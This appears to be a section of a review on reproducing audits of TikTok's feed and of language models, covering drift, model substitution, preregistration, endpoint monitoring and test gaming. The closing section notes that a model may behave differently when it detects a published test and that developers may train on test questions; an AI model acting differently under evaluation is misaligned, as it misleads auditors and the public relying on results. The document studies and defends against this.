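For each test, the researchers ran two new accounts at the same time. The control account only watched videos. The other account differed in one respect, such as watching some videos for longer, liking them, following their creators or connecting from another country. Each account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The researchers compared the hashtags and popularity of the videos in the two feeds.

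The work took about nine person-months. The code published with the first study lacked essential parts, and the link to the second study's code didn't work. TikTok had also changed, with advertisements now making up about one item in four, and the structure of its web pages changed several times during the work. The first study's accounts had simulated an interest in a sports event held that year, so the researchers had to choose new interests. TikTok banned five of their accounts during the audit and 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to abandon the audit there.

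Some of the earlier results held. A user's location still had a strong effect on the feed. About 36% of the recommended videos matched an account's interests, within the 2024 study's range of 30–50%.

Other results changed. In the earlier studies, following a creator affected the feed most, and watching a video mattered about as much as liking one. In 2025, watching had the strongest effect. The earlier studies also found little extra effect once a user had watched three-quarters of a video, but in 2025 accounts that played videos four times received noticeably more of the same kind. The feeds of identical accounts were about 10% similar, down from 35% in the first study, so there was more noise to allow for.

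The new ranking of actions is based on small differences. During a test, watching made the two feeds only one or two percentage points less alike, and the researchers ran most of the tests once.

An audit's findings also depend on the choice of metric. The researchers expected a personalised feed to contain less popular videos, because the recommender should move from general hits to niche interests. By this measure, liking videos and following creators at random had a large effect. Average popularity fell by 67% for these accounts and by 18% for their controls. Watching random videos for longer seemed to have no such effect, since popularity fell by 2% for those accounts and by 38% for their controls. When the researchers compared hashtags instead, watching for longer had the largest effect.

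After the audit, the researchers used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their test accounts. The records listed the watched videos almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts used through the website, but those made in the mobile app appeared. TikTok may therefore have ignored most of the test accounts' likes and follows, in which case watching came first partly because it was the only action that counted. Without the records, that result would have looked like a change in TikTok's priorities.

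Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of their tests soon afterwards with new accounts and found no significant differences, so their results were reliable at least over a short period. The earlier teams' results could not be reproduced from the published record. Those teams also hadn't released the videos their accounts saw, so nobody can now tell whether TikTok's algorithm changed or only its content. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a later audit of TikTok's advertising, still lists low reproducibility and short-lived results among the weaknesses of current audits.

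### Repeating an audit of AI investors

An auditor of a language model can avoid some of these problems by sending the model exactly the same text each time. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, did this to find out how long an audit's result remains true.

Facchini had language models from five providers act as investors. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, making 248,400 calls to the models in all.

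In every round, every model gave more money on average to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. This premium was useful because it was large enough to track over time. Facchini doesn't claim it is unfair, since an investor might have reasons for it. In the last round, Facchini also tried six pitches on six models, and the premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations.

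The table shows what happened to the four models from the first round. It gives the premium as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the amounts vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Original model | What became of it | Notice promised | Notice given | Premium in 2025 | Successor's premium in September 2026 |
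|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available; shutdown due 14 January 2027 | 6 months | 3 months | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down 1 June 2026 | None | 3.5 months | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, hosted by Together AI | Withdrawn from the service used in the audit, 14 May 2026 | 2–3 weeks | Only a removal date found | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired 31 May 2026 | 6 months | 3 months | 0.23 | 0.51 |

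Only GPT-4.1 could be tested again under the same name. Its premium fell from 0.47 (about €17,000) to 0.37 (about €13,000) in a year. Five weeks later it was 0.38, a change about a tenth as large.

The evidence that the premium itself fell is mixed. The fall was significant when Facchini treated every call as a separate observation, but not in a stricter test based on the 36 founder names, which better indicates what would happen with other names. But when Facchini tested nine effects of gender, origin and university together, the overall pattern had changed significantly even by the stricter test. For example, GPT-4.1 gave more to founders with French names than to those with white American names in 2025, but not a year later.

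Comparing the successors by Cohen's *d* alone would be misleading. Mistral's premium more than doubled by this measure because the newer model's investments varied much less. In euros, the premium fell from about €24,000 to €20,000, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

DeepSeek's newer model gave funded founders from elite universities €9,403 more than other funded founders, down from €30,435 with the older model. But the elite founders' advantage in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

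Five weeks may not be a good baseline for every model. Between September and October 2026, the premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a larger change than GPT-4.1's over a year. The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated each test only once, so lasting changes are hard to separate from ordinary variation.

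### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date without changing the name customers use for the model. One is version drift, in which the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for instance by adding a safety filter or altering the default settings. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output.

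In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Since 8 October 2026, for example, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but the model's replies contain no notice of it. Facchini suspects version drift in GPT-4.1 but can't rule out that OpenAI replaced the model.

The notice periods are too short to protect a yearly audit. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year, but no provider in the study promised more than six months' notice before withdrawing a model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Facchini also found no contract that guaranteed customers an unchanged model.

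Because the premium persisted from one model to the next, Facchini suggests auditing whole classes of models instead of one at a time. This would work for a bias they all share. But in the earlier test of 14 models as recruiters, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names and most of the later models favoured Black-sounding ones. Auditors can't assume a bias will persist, or even keep the same direction, without testing the newer models.

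### Four causes of disagreement

Two audits can disagree because of chance or because the system, its surroundings or the audit method changed. A platform's surroundings include what people post and how they behave. To isolate one of these four causes, auditors have to keep the other three as constant as possible.

| Cause | Comparison that isolates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The same test, run twice at the same time | Two identical TikTok accounts |
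| Changed system | The old and new versions, given the same inputs on the same day | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both tested on 14 September 2026 |
| Changed surroundings | One version of the system, run on old and new content | TikTok runs its current feed on last year's videos and this year's |
| Changed method | The old and new methods, applied to the same data | Popularity and hashtags, both measured in the same TikTok feeds |

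In an invented example, self-harm videos make up 4% of what TikTok shows "lonely" test accounts in 2025 and 2% in 2026. Identical accounts running at the same time differ by about 0.2 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

The second team then applies its own labelling rules to the saved videos from 2025 and gets 3% instead of 4%. The change of method therefore accounts for one point. Next, TikTok runs the 2025 version of its feed on the videos available in 2026, and the share is 2.6%. The change in what people post accounts for another 0.4 points, and the change in the feed accounts for the remaining 0.6:

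**4.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 (method) + 0.4 (surroundings) + 0.6 (system)**

TikTok's feed has improved, but less than a third as much as the two published figures suggest. The split between surroundings and system is approximate, because it can depend on whether TikTok changes the surroundings or the system first in its calculation.

Outsiders could do the relabelling if the first team had saved its videos. Only TikTok could run an old version of its feed, but outsiders can partly make up for that by using control accounts. An election that fills every feed with politics also affects the control account, so auditors should compare the gap between the accounts from year to year, as well as the raw shares.

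A fixed prompt removes much of this difficulty for a language model, as in Facchini's study. A fixed prompt doesn't help if the model searches the web before answering, because the web will have changed by the time the audit is repeated.

Two audits can also produce the same result even though the system has changed between them. If people post twice as many self-harm videos and TikTok becomes twice as good at filtering them out, their share of the feed may stay the same.

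### Recommended practices and the evidence for them

Researchers recommend several practices for keeping these causes apart. They have tested some of them, but others are only proposals.

| Practice | Cause it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Control runs | Chance | Used in both repeat studies, where they revealed large differences between identical runs |
| Shared scenario definitions | Changed method | Proposed |
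| Published code, prompts and data | Changed method | The TikTok study shows the cost of doing without them |
| Preregistration | Changed method | One version tested, with good results |
| Several metrics | Changed method | Both repeat studies show that one metric can mislead |
| Recorded model versions | Changed system | Proposed; tests show that a name alone can be wrong |
| Stated validity conditions | Changed system or surroundings | Proposed |
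| Re-audits triggered by changes | Changed system or surroundings | Proposed |
| Continuous monitoring | Changed system | Tested on planted changes and on live services |

### Keeping chance and method under control

Control runs work best when the accounts start out the same. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* copies test accounts after one initial run, so that each copy begins with the same history. Any later difference between two copies is then due to chance or to what the auditors made them do, not to different videos seen on the first day.

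Even a finding from a carefully controlled audit deserves some caution until someone repeats the audit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that in the social and behavioural sciences, repeat studies typically find effects less than half the size of the originals.

A shared scenario definition helps two teams test the same thing. If one team's scenario concerns users in a crisis and the other's concerns all young users, their results may differ even if both are right. Meßmer and Degeling want auditors to describe every scenario in the same form, so that others can compare audits of one platform over time or of different platforms. Meßmer and Degeling haven't tested whether two teams working from the same definition reach similar results.

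Auditors should also publish their code, prompts and settings, along with as much of the collected data as privacy allows. Facchini had saved the prompts from both years and could show that they were identical, so a change of wording couldn't explain the change in GPT-4.1. Meßmer and Degeling add that the report should describe how the platform worked at the time of the audit. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to keep the supporting documents for their own risk assessments for at least three years.

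Preregistration means recording a time-stamped plan for a test before seeing the results. This makes it harder for auditors to try several methods and report only the most striking answer. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol. Evaluators decide on their goals, design the test and plan the project, then register all this before collecting data. At the end they must explain every departure from the plan. The paper's worked examples, including a red-teaming exercise, illustrate the protocol but don't test whether it makes findings more reproducible.

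Few evaluators seem to preregister. *Evaluation Cards*, a reporting format for AI tests, includes a field for preregistration, but its creators found the field empty for all 635 benchmarks they checked, according to Manifund's funding proposal *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI journals and conferences don't require preregistration. It adds that preregistering can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers who do it recommend it on the whole.

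Ordinary preregistration has a loophole when the test uses an AI model that is already available. A researcher can try 20 prompts in private, choose the one that gives the desired result and then register it as the plan. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that the researcher register the prompts, the settings and rules for which future models are suitable, then run the test on the first suitable model released.

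They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to identify which scientific reviews in a set were written by AI. All the reviews dated from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, so the right answer was none. The researchers tested 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for cases where a model wrongly labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written. In 73.9% of these cases, the same prompt and settings did not produce the false result on the next model. In the other task, which was about diets, the figure was 72.7%.

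Thomas and colleagues then followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment in March 2026 and waited for the next suitable model, which was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven combinations that had produced false results on the previous model did not do so on the new one.

This protocol could help auditors who use an AI judge to label conversations, because it prevents them from choosing the judge's instructions to suit the conclusion they want. It can't replace testing a particular product, such as a current chatbot that might give dangerous advice, because each new model is a different system.

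Auditors can't preregister an open-ended search for risks, but once a red team has found a failure, the auditors can preregister how they will measure it.

The plan should name a main metric and several others, since a single metric can mislead, as popularity did in the TikTok study. But an auditor who calculates ten metrics without a plan can easily pick the most dramatic result, so the report should include the results for every metric.

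### Noticing when the system changes

An auditor should record the exact version tested, the date, the settings and the company that supplied access. Facchini wants providers to state in every reply which model produced it. In the 2025 round, the audit software didn't save this information, which is partly why nobody can determine what happened to GPT-4.1.

The recorded model name can also be wrong. *AgentProv* (2026) cites tests of 24 services that resell access to well-known models, in which 45.8% of the services failed a check of the model's identity. One service that claimed to offer GPT-5 was using GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. An auditor who tested that service would have attributed GLM-4-9B's faults to GPT-5.

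An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, so comparing a few answers is a poor way to detect whether a model has been switched. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore asks the reseller's service and the official one the same simple multiple-choice questions many times and compares how often each answer appears.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to monitor one service over time. The software regularly sends the service the same set of prompts, totaling 800 short requests, and measures how far the answers differ from an earlier set. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, it mixes the two sets of answers and splits them at random many times. If only three of 1,000 random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely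 explanation. The software adds up this evidence from check to check and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

The researchers tested the software by secretly changing a model they were running themselves. The software detected four of the five kinds of change at the next check, including switches to a different model and to a compressed version of the same one. It needed 18 checks to detect the fifth, a small reduction in the setting that controls randomness.

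They then monitored several companies that offered the same open model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, the developer's own service showed no changes, while nearly every check of another company's service set off the alarm. The following month, a third company confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to different hardware after a breakdown. Two audits of Kimi K2 could therefore disagree just because the auditors used different companies' services.

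Monitoring can be cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. They estimate that hourly checks of one service would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

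They checked 189 live services every hour for more than four months. At Fireworks, one of the providers, they detected changes at a rate of about 2.2 per service per year. But only 23% of the services they could reach through a large marketplace reveal the probabilities the method needs.

Neither monitoring system shows whether a change matters. A move to new hardware could set off an alarm without making any answer more dangerous, while a new safety filter might set off the same alarm and make an old finding about harmful advice obsolete. Monitoring is therefore best used to decide when to repeat the relevant parts of an audit.

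*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) argues that automated test accounts could make long-term audits of online platforms possible without much manual work. But auditors have to write separate software for each platform and adjust it for every new question, and the TikTok researchers had to keep repairing theirs.

### When a finding should expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. A report on the chatbot that recommended a double dose of blood thinner might specify that the chatbot's 3% failure rate applies to one version of the model, with one set of safety filters, answering questions in English. The rate would lapse if the developer replaced the model or changed the filters. The warning should stay in place until someone tests the new version, because the change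 may not have fixed the problem.

They also suggest timing audits to match how quickly things change. Auditors could examine a company's safety culture once or twice a year, review its controls after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor its models' behaviour continuously. Facchini would call for a new audit after a notice that a model is about to be shut down, a redirection to another model or an alarm from monitoring software.

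It is hard to decide how large a change must be to require a new audit. Auditors could never finish if every small update required a full audit, but a company that decided which updates were important could avoid an audit by calling every update minor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this yet. A reasonable approach would be to rerun a small, fixed part of the original test after every alarm, and repeat the whole audit if the result falls outside the range of the earlier control runs.

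### Can companies game a published test?

Making an audit reproducible also makes it easier to cheat on. If auditors publish their questions, a developer can train its model on them, or correct only the answers they cover. A developer can also train on the questions by accident, because models are trained on text from the internet. A model may also behave differently when it detects a published test.

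Meßmer and Degeling describe how a platform could do something similar by banning the hashtags that auditors used to find self-harm videos. Users would switch to new hashtags, and a second team that repeated the audit exactly would find fewer self-harm videos, even if users saw as many as before.

One answer is to keep part of the test secret. Auditors might write 1,000 questions about medicines and publish only 300, chosen at random. If the chatbot later fails 1% of the public questions and 4% of the secret ones, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer has probably fixed the published questions without fixing the underlying fault.

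Test questions won't stay secret for long if the company can read them when auditors use its service. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on test questions without permission. The secure test environments described earlier would also help. Auditors can also add "canary" data, which is distinctive text that appears nowhere else. If a later model can reproduce it, the developer has probably trained on the test. Failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the developer didn't, because a model may learn from the test without being able to repeat the canary.

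Secrecy makes it harder for the public to check an audit, but auditors can partly make up for this by sharing the details in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving regulators the full report in some cases and publishing a shorter version. A second auditor with the same access could repeat the work. Auditors can also preregister a secret plan by publishing its hash, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered the plan. These are proposals, and if only a few approved auditors can reproduce a finding, everyone else still has to trust them.

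How much of an audit to keep secret should depend on the harm it tests for. Questions about making a nerve agent may be dangerous to publish at all. For the TikTok audits, missing code and data have so far caused more trouble than gaming of the audits, which is a good case for publishing nearly everything.

Auditors can also publish their secret questions once they have written replacements, so that outsiders can check the old results. Before they retire the old questions, they should test the same model on both sets on the same day. Otherwise, if the new questions are easier, next year's audit will make the model look safer than it is.
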